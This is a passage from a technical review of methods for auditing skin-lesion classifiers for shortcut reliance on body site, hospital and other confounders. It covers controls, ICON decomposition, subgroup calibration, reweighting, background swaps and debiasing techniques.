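The second set covers only three features because regression structures gave 37 training pairs, fewer than the team's preset minimum of 50. The four networks for each feature learned from the same pairs, so 16 out of 16 should count as success on four features rather than as 16 independent successes.

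The concept activation vectors failed on all four vision transformers and on one convolutional network, partly because of how the method computes its score. The score is the share of pictures in which a small step towards the concept raises the logit. In the last layers that the team tested in convolutional networks, the step raises the logit for either every picture or none, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Visual concept ranking averages the size of the slope instead of counting how often it is positive, so it might do better or worse on these controls.

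The perfect result for fitting logits to scores is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because such a fit goes wrong when features occur together, and the matching had removed most of that overlap. Matched controls can show that an audit detects body site, but showing that age or hospital doesn't mislead it requires a control in which those cues still occur with the site.

### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

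The first negative control responded to edits almost half as strongly as the melanoma classifiers, once the team divided each response by the SD of that model's logits on real pictures. Before this adjustment its result had seemed clean, because its largest response to any edit was 0.091 logits, against a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. But its logits also barely varied on real pictures, with an SD of 0.12 compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers.

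Another 17 networks were trained on shuffled labels, bringing the total to 18. Across all 18, 13% of the tests gave a significant positive effect. Four of these networks would have passed the positive control as pigmentation detectors, and one as a pigment-network detector. Their responses were real but had nothing to do with melanoma. A network that has learned nothing useful still reacts when a lesion gets darker, and a test on many generated pictures can make even a tiny reaction significant.

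A better measure, which the team devised after seeing the results, is the standardised margin:

margin = (effect of the target − largest effect of any other feature) / SD of the logits on real pictures

For pigment network and blood vessels, every matched control had a larger margin than every shuffled-label network. The same was true of seven of the eight pigmentation controls. The controls for regression structures had margins near 0, even though they had passed the original rule.

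The shuffled-label networks were also the baseline for the melanoma results. The pigmentation edit raised the logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 and all six trained on HAM10000. In the six main ISIC classifiers, the average effect was 1.01 SD, about four times the average of 0.23 SD in the shuffled-label networks. It exceeded the 95th percentile of those networks, 0.88 SD, though 18 networks are too few to estimate that percentile precisely.

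For body site, the drop in the logit on scalp backgrounds should be clearly larger than the drops in a set of networks trained on shuffled labels, measured on the same scale. A significant drop alone isn't enough, because hair changes a large part of the picture and those networks might respond to it too.

### Body site rarely varies alone

Body site is harder to isolate than a veil because many other things vary with it. *Occupational Sun Exposure and Melanoma Development* (Whiteman, Williams and Thompson, 2026) reports that melanomas on the trunk are most common in middle age, while those on the face, ears, neck and male scalp peak later. The usual sites also differ between men and women. Age may change how the skin looks as well, which is why *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025) treats it as a confounder in HAM10000.

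The association between body site and diagnosis can even reverse from one hospital to another. Chamarthi, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*, counted melanomas and moles in the HAM10000, BCN (Barcelona) and MSK (New York) collections. The table gives melanomas as a share of melanomas and moles combined.

| Collection | Body, age 30 or under | Body, over 30 | Head and neck, over 30 | Palms and soles, over 30 |
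|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 4% | 10% | 45% | 7% |
| BCN | 8% | 41% | 66% | 65% |
| MSK | 8% | 31% | 60% | Not listed |

The head and neck figure for HAM10000 is much higher than the 14.5% in the earlier counts, partly because this table leaves out all other diagnoses. In HAM10000, lesions on the palms and soles of people over 30 are less likely to be melanoma than lesions elsewhere on the body, but in BCN they are more likely to be. Someone who audits a classifier on pooled pictures and examines only site could easily mistake its response to the hospital for a response to the site.

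### Weighing many concepts together

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for concepts that occur together. ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, given all the other concepts and the diagnosis, whereas a probe tests for one concept at a time.

It works in two steps. The first finds the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of activations that vary together most strongly, subtracts them, and repeats until a new pair adds almost nothing. The second divides the explained variation among the concepts. Within each mix, it adds the concepts one at a time, starting with the largest weight, and credits each only with what the earlier ones left unexplained. For any layer,

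sum of all concepts' shares + diagnosis share + unexplained share = 1

Suppose "scalp" alone explains 30% of the variation in a logit, "hair" alone explains 25%, and the two together explain 32%. A method that tests one concept at a time would rate both as important. ICON assigns 30% to scalp and the remaining 2% to hair if scalp has the larger weight, or 25% to hair and the remaining 7% to scalp if hair does.

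The team tested ICON on 24,536 dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019. They added a microscope-style border to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a network on each version. The part of the accuracy that depended on the border rose from 0.2 percentage points at 10% to 7.0 points at 90%. The border's ICON share in the final layer rose from about 0 to 43%.

That 43% is a share of only the variation in the layer that the 18 listed concepts and diagnoses explained. In the network trained with a border on 40% of melanomas, they left 42% of the final layer's variation unexplained. In the hidden layers of that network and the border-free one, they left about 80% or more unexplained.

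Two further tests checked for false alarms. In the first, the team audited the network trained on images without borders, using pictures in which the correlation between border and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's figure for the border stayed below 1% throughout, while the probe's reached as much as 12%. Two versions of concept activation vectors also gave the border substantial importance.

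In the second test, the team added a timestamp to some of the pictures with a border, then audited a network that had learned the border but had not been trained on images with timestamps. ICON again stayed below 1%. The probe's score rose as the two marks occurred together more often, and one version of the concept vectors fluctuated between 0.5% and 11%.

Achara and colleagues found a similar weakness in probes. Their probes predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.924 from an X-ray network trained with sex as a strong shortcut, and with an AUC of 0.909 from one trained on balanced data. The gap was wider with another network design (0.877 against 0.758), so probes are sometimes more informative than this.

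### What ICON could miss

ICON avoids false alarms partly by assigning shared variation to the strongest concept, which could hide a real body-site shortcut. For example, a network may recognise a scalp by its hair. If the auditor lists both "hair" and "scalp", ICON could assign hair nearly all the variation that the two explain, and the low share for scalp would look like evidence that the network ignores body site. The diagnosis is also on the list, and could receive part of the site's share wherever site and melanoma are correlated.

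The team's simulations don't settle how serious this is. They trained 90 networks on drawn images and supplied concepts from a pool of 100, and ICON's estimates for the hidden layers were closer to the truth than those of seven other methods. But the concepts that affected the images were independent of one another, and the correlated ones were decoys that had no effect. Hair, sun damage and body site, by contrast, all affect the image and vary together.

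ICON also assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, and it can't identify a concept that is missing from the list. Rane and colleagues recommend following it with a direct test. They did this for a network that seemed to detect binge drinking from brain scans, after ICON suggested that the network was relying on sex. When they retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone auditing a classifier for body-site shortcuts could group hair, skin grooves and recorded site as one family of concepts, then change the background to check the result.

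### A positive control for body site

The simplest positive control is a classifier trained on data in which body site fully predicts the label. For example, one could label every head and neck picture 1 and every picture from elsewhere on the body 0, whatever the diagnosis. Liao and Luo trained a network to predict body site alongside the diagnosis, which shows that networks can learn such a task.

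The pictures need matching, as in the study by Rahman and colleagues. Each head or neck picture should have a partner from elsewhere on the body with the same diagnosis, from the same hospital, and from a patient of the same sex and similar age. It would be a mistake to label melanomas 1 and moles 0 and then keep only melanomas from the head and moles from the trunk. Site would predict the label perfectly, but so would the lesion, and the network might ignore the background.

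There seem to be enough pictures for this. The counts from Chamarthi and colleagues would allow up to 1,444 head and neck pairs matched on collection and diagnosis, all from patients over 30, and 515 pairs for palms and soles. Closer matching on age and sex would reduce those numbers, but Rahman's second set of controls worked with only 109 to 190 training pairs per feature.

Matching on hair and skin texture would remove the cue that the control is supposed to learn, because they are how a picture shows the body site. It is less clear whether to match on sun damage, so it would be sensible to train one control with it matched and another without.

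Even in a well-matched control, the pigment pattern inside a lesion could reveal that it is on the face. To rule that out, the auditor could paste the same lesions onto both kinds of background, as Carrión and Norouzi did for another purpose, so that only the surrounding skin predicts the label. Adding faint noise to the whole picture, like that used by Boland and colleagues, would be an easier first test of whether the audit can find any diffuse cue.

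The use of site is also easy to detect in a control where site fully predicts the label. A clinical classifier might use site only to shift a score that depends mostly on the lesion. The auditor should therefore train more controls to diagnose melanoma, using data in which the link between site and diagnosis is progressively weaker, and find when the audit stops detecting the use of site. To test for false alarms, as with Rane's border-free network, the auditor could train a classifier on data without this link and audit it on pictures in which melanoma and site are correlated.

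## How should a clinical model be audited for reliance on body site?

An audit can start with a hospital's records and move on to experiments that need more access to the classifier.

| Step | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Measure how well site alone predicts the diagnosis | Diagnosis and body site for each lesion |
| 2. Report results within each site | The classifier's scores as well |
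| 3. Test whether scores depend on site once the diagnosis is fixed | The same scores |
| 4. Change the association between site and diagnosis | The same scores to reweight the test set, or the training setup to retrain |
| 5. Change the site in the picture | The ability to run the classifier on altered pictures |

A hospital could do most of this audit on a classifier it has bought, without access to the model's internals, as long as it records the body site of each lesion.

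### Step 1: score a model that sees only the site

The auditor tabulates diagnosis by body site and gives every lesion a score equal to the share of malignant lesions at its site. Suppose 80% of cancers and 40% of benign lesions are on the trunk, and the rest are on the face. The trunk then gets the higher score. A random cancer outscores a random benign lesion if the cancer is on the trunk and the benign lesion is on the face, and a tie counts as half:

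AUC = 0.8 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70

This "model" uses no information about a lesion's appearance. It gives all lesions on the trunk the same score, and likewise all lesions on the face, so its AUC within either site is 0.50.

Real associations are weaker, at least for coarse groups of sites. Fogelberg, Chamarthi and colleagues (2023) first published the counts of melanomas and moles given earlier for HAM10000, BCN (Barcelona) and MSK (New York) in *Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets*. Based on these counts, scoring lesions by site alone gives an AUC of about 0.58 in each collection for patients over 30. The ranking of sites differs somewhat between collections, so scoring the Barcelona lesions by the HAM10000 ranking, which puts palms and soles last, lowers the AUC to 0.54.

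Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, automated this kind of check with a method called G-AUDIT. It scores each recorded attribute for utility (how much it reveals about the label) and detectability (how well a network can read it from the picture). On the ISIC 2019 training set, body site had a utility of 0.012 and a detectability of 0.169. The image's original height in pixels scored higher on both, at 0.050 and 0.887. Networks could still detect the original height after the team resized and cropped every picture to the same dimensions, probably because it correlates with the camera or clinic.

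On these figures, the hospital is a bigger risk than body site. But utility is an average over the whole dataset, so a rare site hardly affects it. ISIC 2019 also pools images from different hospitals, so opposite associations at different hospitals can partly cancel out.

### Step 2: report results within each site

Two hypothetical classifiers judge lesions equally well. Classifier A responds only to the lesion. Classifier B also adjusts correctly for site in the example above, where the odds of malignancy are six times as high on the trunk as on the face. Its logit is therefore ln 6 = 1.79 higher for a lesion on the trunk than for the same lesion on the face. Half the lesions in the test set are malignant, and the threshold is 0.5. The evidence from the lesion follows a bell curve with the same spread for malignant and benign lesions.

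| | A: lesion only | B: lesion and site |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all lesions | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| AUC within each site | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity, all lesions | 72% | 78% |
| Sensitivity, trunk | 72% | 88% |
| Sensitivity, face | 72% | 37% |
| Specificity, all lesions | 72% | 76% |
| Specificity, trunk | 72% | 51% |
| Specificity, face | 72% | 94% |

B does better on all three pooled figures, but it misses nearly two thirds of the cancers on the face. The AUC within each site doesn't reveal this either, because lowering every facial score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. An auditor has to check sensitivity at each site, using the threshold the clinic will use.

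An audit can also check calibration at each site. A classifier is calibrated if, among lesions to which it gives a 30% chance of malignancy, about 30% are malignant. B is calibrated at both sites, but A is not. A lesion that A scores at 50% has a 25% chance of being malignant on the face and 67% on the trunk. So good calibration within each site doesn't guarantee that a classifier catches cancers there, and equal sensitivity across sites doesn't guarantee good calibration. If B were moved to another clinic, a calibration check would also show whether its adjustment for site was wrong there.

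Dominique (2025) tested the three leading algorithms from the ISIC 2020 competition by sex, skin tone and age, and found that they often overestimated risk and were poorly calibrated on new data. To run the same test by body site, an auditor would only need to add each lesion's body site to the records.

Results for rare sites are imprecise. HAM10000 has 15 melanomas from the palms and soles of patients over 30. A classifier that caught 12 of them would have a sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 93%. Fogelberg's team dropped every group with 200 or fewer images, including mouth and genital lesions, for which it had 19 melanomas and 15 moles. An audit should report these counts even when they are too small to support a conclusion, because otherwise readers won't know that the site wasn't tested.

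The choice of performance measure also matters. Chamarthi and colleagues trained a network on HAM10000 lesions from the trunk and limbs of patients over 30, then tested it on other groups. They reported the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas as the threshold varies. For random guessing, AUPRC equals the share of melanomas in the group.

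| Patients over 30 | Share of melanomas (guessing) | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, head and neck | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| HAM10000, palms and soles | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| BCN, trunk and limbs | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| BCN, head and neck | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| BCN, palms and soles | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| MSK, trunk and limbs | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| MSK, head and neck | 0.60 | 0.68 |

On palms and soles, the network beat guessing by 0.30 in HAM10000 but by only 0.12 in Barcelona, even though the Barcelona result looks like the best. Relative to guessing, it did worst on trunk and limb lesions from New York, although it had trained on lesions from the same part of the body. Changing the hospital can therefore reduce performance as much as changing the body site, so the auditor should compare sites within one hospital. When Fogelberg's team plotted the image features, the hospitals also formed more distinct groups than the body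 sites within HAM10000 did.

These results can't show a learned site shortcut, because the network trained on one broad body region and so couldn't learn that melanoma is more common at some sites than at others. Any weakness on palms or faces would have come from unfamiliar lesions or skin. A performance gap between sites in an ordinary classifier doesn't show a shortcut either, since it could have the same causes or arise because the cancers at one site are harder to recognise.

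Matching helps narrow down the cause of a performance gap. Glocker and colleagues resampled their chest X-ray test sets to correct for statistical differences between patient groups. A reported gap in recognising X-rays with no disease disappeared, but a gap for Black patients with fluid around the lungs remained. To test for reliance on body site, an auditor could match facial and trunk lesions on diagnosis, age and hospital before comparing the model's performance on them.

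### Step 3: hold the diagnosis fixed

Even a perfect classifier gives higher scores, on average, at sites where melanoma is more common. To find out whether it also responds to site, the auditor can compare lesions that have the same diagnosis. If trunk melanomas score higher than facial melanomas, and trunk moles higher than facial moles, the scores depend on site in a way that the diagnosis doesn't explain. In symbols, the test is whether

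X ⊥̸ Ŷ | Y

where X is the feature, Ŷ the classifier's prediction and Y the true diagnosis. The crossed-out sign means "not independent of", and the bar means "once Y is fixed".

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues applied this idea to skin classifiers in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (2021), using three statistical tests. For each image, the simplest test subtracts the average for that diagnosis from both the prediction and the feature value. It then squares the correlation between the two sets of remainders, which gives the share of the remaining variation in the predictions that the feature explains. The team counted a result as significant if it exceeded 99% of the results from 1,000 shuffles of the values. For the invented classifiers, site explains 31% of the remaining variation in B's logits and none in A's.

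That test detects only straight-line relationships. The second checks whether a decision tree can predict one variable better when given the other. The third, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), can detect curved relationships. The tests often disagreed, so the team counted a feature as used if at least two were positive.

The tests covered 23 classifiers, but 15 were variants of a few networks and the other eight were the separate diagnosis outputs of one ensemble. By majority vote of the tests, 22 classifiers used the coloured patches found in many ISIC pictures of moles, 20 used the patient's age, 14 used skin colour and four used sex. Skin colour was measured from a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of each picture, so the measure could also reflect the lighting or the camera.

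To check the method, the team tested four features that should hardly matter, such as the lesion's angle in the frame and the picture's number in the archive. The paper reports two positive votes out of 92, though its table shows a third. HSIC alone was positive 12 times, far more often than its 1% significance level would suggest, which is a good reason not to rely on it by itself. Both reported positives were for the archive number. Pictures from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the ensemble may have detected a real difference between hospitals.

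Reimers and colleagues did not test body site, but their method needs only scores, diagnoses and site labels, and HAM10000 supplies site labels for many of its pictures. The results would be harder to interpret than to obtain. Reimers and colleagues infer that a classifier uses any feature that tests positive, which assumes that the feature can be separated from everything else in the picture, and body site is hard to separate. If facial melanomas tend to be flatter and paler than trunk melanomas, a classifier given only the lesion will score them lower, and the test for site will be positive. Holding the lesion's subtype, the hospital and the patient's age fixed along with the diagnosis would make a positive result more convincing. The method can also miss effects on individual patients that leave the overall distribution unchanged.

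### Step 4: weaken or reverse the association

If a classifier benefits from the link between site and diagnosis, its AUC should fall when the link goes away. The auditor can remove the link from an existing test set by weighting each lesion by

w = 1 / P(its diagnosis | its site)

In the example, two thirds of trunk lesions and a quarter of facial lesions are malignant. Each trunk cancer gets a weight of 1.5 and each benign trunk lesion 3, while each facial cancer gets 4 and each benign facial lesion 1.33. Cancers and benign lesions then carry equal total weight at each site. The auditor can also reverse the link between site and malignancy, so that 40% of cancers and 80% of benign lesions are on the trunk.

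| Test set | AUC of A | AUC of B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Link removed | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Link reversed | 0.80 | 0.63 |

B looks better than A only while the link holds. The weights can get large with real data. To balance palms and soles in HAM10000, each of the 15 melanomas would need to count 13.5 times as much as each mole, so one misclassified image could noticeably change the result.

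In *DREAM* (2025), a preprint first posted in 2024, Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues used both reversal and reweighting to study a different attribute, the patient's sex. They trained vision transformers to predict sex from 45,924 dermoscopic images in the ISIC archive and tested them on 23,461 images from other hospitals. The average AUC was 0.782, although a person can rarely tell the patient's sex from a dermoscopic image.

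To test how this ability could affect a diagnosis, they trained classifiers to separate melanomas from similar-looking benign lesions. They chose the training pictures so that melanoma was associated with one sex, then tested the classifiers on pictures from other hospitals with the association reversed. The AUC stayed high on held-out pictures with the original association, and even rose as the association got stronger, but it fell on the reversed pictures.

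A moderate association between sex and melanoma lowered the AUC moderately. When the odds of melanoma for women were half those for men in training and twice those for men in the test, the AUC was 6% lower than with no association. When sex predicted melanoma perfectly in training, performance collapsed. The classifiers that scored highest on the ordinary test would therefore perform worst elsewhere.

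Milder reversals also occur naturally. Across the sources in the ISIC archive, the odds ratio for melanoma in women compared with men ranged from 0.475 to 1.185. The reversal for palms and soles is larger. Their odds ratio for melanoma compared with the trunk and limbs is 0.67 in HAM10000 and 2.6 in the Barcelona data.

Reweighting came in when Gadgil and colleagues tried to explain how the networks recognised sex. They grouped similar pictures and generated 1,000 pairs of counterfactual images, which gave them a list of seven possible signals: age, hair, stickers, redness, rulers, pigmentation and gel. For each visual signal, they labelled 1,000 pictures by hand and trained a network to label the rest. They then weighted the test pictures so that a signal was equally common in men and women, a technique they call "removal via balancing". The share of performance that the signal explains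 is

share explained = (AUC before balancing − AUC after balancing) / (AUC before balancing − 0.5)

Together, the seven signals explained about 44% of the performance, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.66 after balancing. Hair alone explained about 37%. The 2025 version of the preprint reports a total of about 42%, but only about 15% for networks that predict race from chest X-rays.

Balancing one signal also partly balances anything correlated with it, and the team warns against reading the percentages as causes. Hair could be a partial proxy for body site. Because the usual melanoma sites differ between men and women, a network might predict a patient's sex from the body part shown. Body site was not one of the seven signals and could account for some of the unexplained 56%.

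The same formula would measure how much of a melanoma classifier's performance depends on the link between body site and diagnosis. In the invented example, it gives 29% for B and, correctly, 0 for A.

An auditor with access to the training setup can also vary how strongly the network encodes the attribute. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues gave a diagnostic network a second output that predicted the patient's age. They scaled the training signal from this output up or down, or made it negative, so that the shared layers would encode age more or less strongly. They trained 125 networks for each experiment. If networks that encode age more strongly also have larger gaps in accuracy between young and old patients, the training setup produces an age shortcut.

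For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the rank correlation between encoding and the gap was 0.22. It rose to 0.67 when the team removed X-rays to create an 11-year age difference between patients with and without fluid, and it was not significant when they balanced the ages. Networks trained on the balanced and the skewed data could encode age equally well, yet accuracy changed by about 2% per decade of age in one case and 47% in the other. This is direct evidence that how well a feature can be read from a network is a poor measure of how much the network uses it.

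More surprisingly, Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main reason their skin classifier recognised acne much less well in older patients. Acne patients in the dataset were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the classifier encoded age strongly. But the correlation between age encoding and the performance gap was 0.18 and not significant (p = 0.07). Acne may look different in older people, or the training data may have had too few examples of it in that group. The conclusion is reasonable, but the X-ray correlation that they treated as evidence of a shortcut was only slightly larger, at 0.22.

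In a test for body site, the second output would predict site, and the gap would be the difference in sensitivity and specificity between sites. The test works only if training changes how strongly the network encodes site, which might be difficult to achieve. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) describes a similar attempt to remove information about sex, and attributes its limited success to hair and skin texture, which may be proxies too strong to remove. Hair and skin texture also reveal body site, so the same problem could arise here.

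### Step 5: change the site in the picture

The first four steps use unedited images, in which differences in body site always come with other differences. The last step places the same lesion on several backgrounds, using the type of swap and the controls described earlier, and records the change in the logit.

The size of that change means little until the auditor compares it with the real difference in risk at the clinic:

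error in the logit = change when only the site changes − ln(odds ratio between the sites at the clinic)

If a classifier has learned the HAM10000 association for palms and soles, moving a lesion from the trunk to a palm or sole lowers its melanoma logit by 0.40, the logarithm of 0.67. In Barcelona the logit should instead rise by 0.95, the logarithm of 2.6, so the error is −1.35. The classifier would give a 21% probability of melanoma to a palm or sole lesion whose true probability is 50%. A classifier that ignored site would have an error of −0.95, so in Barcelona, learning the HAM10000 association is worse than learning none. Like the earlier calculations with odds, this assumes that appearance counts equally at every site.

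Changing the background also helps explain a gap found in step 2. If a classifier misses many scalp melanomas but scalp backgrounds barely change its scores, the gap probably has another cause, such as melanomas looking different on the scalp. If scalp backgrounds lower the scores a lot but the test set shows no gap, the scalp melanomas in the test set may have been obvious enough to cross the threshold anyway. An auditor should still report the effect, because the classifier could miss less obvious melanomas.

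### What regulators ask for

Regulators ask for subgroup testing in general terms. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published principles for machine learning in medical devices, under which testing should consider important subgroups and possible confounding factors. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers report results for relevant subgroups. The EU's AI Act will require the instructions for high-risk systems to give their performance for particular groups of people where appropriate, but its rules for AI in medical devices had not begun to apply by late 2026.

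None of these documents singles out body site. It is easy to overlook because it describes a lesion rather than a group of people, and one patient can have lesions at several sites. A maker could report results by age, sex and skin tone and still leave out body site. The G-AUDIT paper has three co-authors who work at the FDA's centre for medical devices, which suggests some interest among researchers there.

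The indications for some devices exclude difficult sites. When the FDA approved MelaFind, an imaging system for pigmented lesions, in 2011, its indications excluded the palms, the soles, the mucous membranes, the skin under the nails and anything within a centimetre of the eye. Nevisense, which measures electrical impedance and was approved in 2017, also excludes hair-covered skin. Such limits protect patients whose lesions are at the excluded sites, if users follow them. They don't help when a classifier underrates cancers on the face compared with the back and its indications allow both sites.

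There is little public evidence on how classifiers perform at each body site where their use is permitted. Researchers have tested marketed classifiers for the effects of surgical ink and differences between the sexes. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) cites one such analysis of an approved network. It isn't clear that any maker has published sensitivity and calibration separately for the face, scalp, trunk, palms and soles. A hospital choosing a classifier should ask for those figures and the number of cancers each is based on.

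## Can the reliance be removed once it is found?

Suppose an audit has shown that scalp backgrounds lower a classifier's scores more than the cancer rate on the scalp justifies. The developer can try to fix this by changing the pictures, the training data or the network. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but mostly on ink, rulers and artificial marks. None of the studies described here set out to remove reliance on body site, so their relevance depends on how well each method works on a cue that is spread across the image.

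### Cutting the skin out of the picture

The obvious fix is to hide everything except the lesion during training and use. In *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (2021), researchers trained networks to separate melanomas from naevi on either whole dermoscopic images or images from which a segmentation network had removed the surrounding skin. They trained each kind of network five times on HAM10000 and five times on ISIC 2017, then tested them on 688 images. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

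| Test images | HAM10000, whole image | HAM10000, lesion only | ISIC, whole image | ISIC, lesion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.7% | 75.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% |
| Same collection as training | 89.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| Other collections | 57.6% | 69.9% | 77.6% | 78.2% |

Lesion-only networks did slightly worse on their own collection and better on others, as expected if segmentation had removed shortcuts. But the large gain for HAM10000 came from PH2, a Portuguese collection in which most images have black corners. Segmentation raised balanced accuracy there from 63.2% to 84.4%, and just cropping off the corners raised it to 79.6%. About three quarters of that gain may therefore have come from removing this localised cue.

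On images from two German university hospitals, segmentation lowered balanced accuracy by about five points for both training sets, and the team suspects poor outlines. Better outlines may not solve the problem. When the team replaced the program's outlines on PH2 with a dermatologist's, the lesion-only ISIC networks fell from 86.4% to 76.1%, apparently because they had adapted to the way the program draws outlines.

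*The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* likewise found no way of using lesion outlines that significantly improved melanoma classification. Cropping with a margin around the lesion helped with seborrhoeic keratoses, but the margin leaves skin texture in view. Even a tight outline removes only what lies outside the lesion, so the camera's tint and the pigment patterns typical of faces or soles remain inside it.

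### Using lesion outlines only in training

Rahi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification*, also found that restricting the input to the lesion lowered balanced accuracy. On the seven diagnostic groups of HAM10000, it fell from 0.720 with whole images to 0.657 with only the lesion region, even when the outlines supplied with the dataset defined that region.

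Their own method, published in July 2026, needs outlines only during training. A "teacher" network receives each whole image and a copy with everything but the lesion blacked out. A smaller "student" network receives only the whole image and learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, its attention map, and the similarities between its lesion and background features. The student reached a balanced accuracy of 0.764. On ISIC 2018 images, without retraining, it reached 0.722, compared with 0.683 for the same network trained normally.

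The student placed 4.4% of its attention outside the lesion, compared with 28% for the ordinary network. This is weak evidence that it uses the background less, because the training directly rewards lesion-centred maps, and a map cell over the lesion can still carry information from the surrounding skin. The student also learns how a lesion relates to its surroundings, so the method isn't designed to make it ignore them. Swapping the backgrounds would have been a better check, but the team didn't do this.

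### Breaking the link in the training data

A developer can also select the training pictures, without editing them, so that melanoma is equally common at every body site. Knowing the site then no longer lowers the training loss by itself. This works for diffuse cues because the developer needs only a site label for each picture and doesn't have to know whether the site shows in pores, hair or something no expert can see.

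In the HAM10000 counts by Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues, melanoma was most common on the face and head, at a rate of 14.5%, compared with 7.9% on the trunk and limbs. Discarding facial melanomas to match the lower rate would lose half of the 102. It would be better to keep every melanoma and discard about 3,000 pictures of other lesions from the remaining sites, which would bring all three groups to 14.5%. That still removes 42% of the pictures, and a network trained on the rest will give melanoma probabilities that are too high for a clinic where melanoma is rarer.

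Balancing a training set on one attribute can unbalance it on another. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* handled this with linear programming, a method for finding the best choice under a set of constraints, to vary the ages in its training sets while keeping equal numbers of men and women. The same approach could balance diagnoses across body sites within each hospital while holding age and sex steady.

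Weighting the training pictures keeps all of them in use. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) treats skin colour as a continuous scale, estimates how performance varies along it for each diagnosis, and sets each picture's training weight accordingly. This suits skin colour because it has no natural categories, though rare combinations of skin colour and diagnosis can still get very large weights.

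Balancing stops rewarding the network for treating facial lesions as safer or more dangerous overall, while still letting it learn that a pigment pattern means one thing on a face and another on a back. Pasting every lesion onto many backgrounds goes further. In the experiment by Attia and Mukherjee, training on swapped backgrounds made predictions much less sensitive to the background. But if the backgrounds include every body site, the network also learns to ignore the site when reading a lesion, which is medically wrong.

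### Penalising marked pixels

Some methods correct a network that has already learned the shortcut. One of the oldest, "right for the right reasons", asks someone to mark the unwanted pixels in each training picture. During further training, it adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = Σᵢ (mᵢ × ∂ ln p / ∂xᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other, so training shrinks the gradients in the marked region and the network stops responding to it.

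Penalizing the network for using a masked part of the image makes sense when the shortcut is a ruler, which has an outline. A tint or a change in brightness has no outline, so the mask has to cover the whole picture, and the penalty then discourages the network from using the lesion too. The surrounding skin is a partial exception, since anyone with an outline of the lesion can mask everything outside it.

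Squaring the gradients also weakens the penalty on cues that cover many pixels. If a cue's effect on the output is spread evenly over n pixels, each gradient is proportional to 1/n, and so is the sum of their squares. A skin texture covering 45,000 pixels therefore gets a penalty 90 times smaller than a ruler covering 500 pixels, even if both change the prediction equally. In the earlier example of twenty hairy patches, where covering any one patch changes nothing, the gradients and the penalty would both be 0.

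### Seven artefacts in 2020, and what came after

Bissoto and colleagues tried to make networks unlearn all seven artefacts they had labelled by hand, including hair and dark corners. They added seven outputs to a diagnostic network, each trained to detect one artefact from the shared features. The layers producing those features received the reversed training signal, so they learned to make detection harder. The method requires no outlines, so it can in principle work on a diffuse cue.

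To test unlearning, the team built "trap sets" in which the link between artefacts and malignancy in the training data was reversed in the test data. An ordinary ResNet18 network had an AUC of 0.447, worse than guessing. Unlearning raised this only to 0.514, while replacing the background with an average image, without unlearning, gave 0.624. On pictures from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, unlearning raised the AUC from 0.722 to 0.760 for dermoscopic images and from 0.658 to 0.682 for clinical ones. More training data and more complex detectors brought no further improvement. The team concluded that such methods were not ready for skin-lesion models and argued that corrections should work on a network's internal features.

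Later work has had more success with one named cue at a time, and with far less labelling. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, needed 70 pictures with a concept and 70 without it. They replaced a network's last layer with one that receives only scores for named concepts, then penalised the new layer for using the unwanted concept. In one dataset, every melanoma picture used for training had dark corners, but the test pictures had them at random. The correction raised accuracy from 60.9% to 83.2%. In a similar test with hair on all the benign training pictures, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 74.9%.

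The gains were much smaller for a diffuse cue that the team hadn't planted. Removing a "dark skin" concept raised the AUC on DDI from 0.634 to 0.646 overall, and from 0.579 to 0.600 for the darkest skin. Poor performance on dark skin also comes from having few pictures of it in training, which removing a concept can't make up for. None of these later studies used the 2020 trap sets, so it isn't clear how well their methods would work on seven linked cues at once.

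### Removing a direction from the network's features

The ClArC methods (short for Class Artifact Compensation) also use concept vectors. They need only a label for whether the cue is present in each picture, and many dermoscopic collections already record body site. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) recommend finding the vector by taking the average activations of pictures with the cue and subtracting the average activations of pictures without it. The direction h is this difference scaled to length 1.

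The correction then changes the activations a of each new picture before they reach the rest of the network:

a′ = a − λh, with λ = a · h − c

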